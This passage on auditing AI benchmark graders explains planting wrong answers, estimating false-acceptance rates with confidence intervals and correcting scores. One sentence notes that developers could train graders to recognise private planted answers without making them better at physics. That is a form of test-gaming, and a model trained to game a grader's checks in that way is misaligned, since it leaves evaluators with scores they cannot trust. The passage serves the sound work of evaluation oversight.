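Here *p* is the share of planted wrong answers that pass, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If 10 of 100 pass, the interval runs from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. If 40 of 400 pass, it narrows to between 7.4 and 13.3 percent. Even if none of 100 pass, the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent.

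A hundred incorrect answers can be enough to correct a benchmark score. Suppose a grader passes 60 percent of a model's answers and is known to accept 90 percent of correct ones. If its false acceptance rate is between 5.5 and 17.4 percent, the correction formula gives a true share of correct answers between about 59 and 64 percent. The same hundred answers are less useful for comparing two versions of a grader. If the old version passes 10 of them and the new one passes 5 of those 10 and no others, the improvement could still be luck, because five changed verdicts would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

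Evaluators have to repeat the audit for each field, because a grader that detects a misuse of Le Chatelier's principle may be much worse at detecting errors about battery electrolytes. They also have to repeat it when the grader's model, prompt or rubric changes, and when the models being graded have been trained on its marks. The planted answers should stay private, because developers could otherwise train graders to recognise them without making the graders any better at physics.

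Testing the grader with planted mistakes takes much less specialist time than having specialists grade everything. If writing and checking one answer took 40 minutes, 100 answers would take about 67 hours, compared with the 2,700 hours needed to read all the long answers in FrontierScience. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones current models make, so specialists should also mark a random sample of the ordinary answers the grader accepted, because any real over-credit would be among them.
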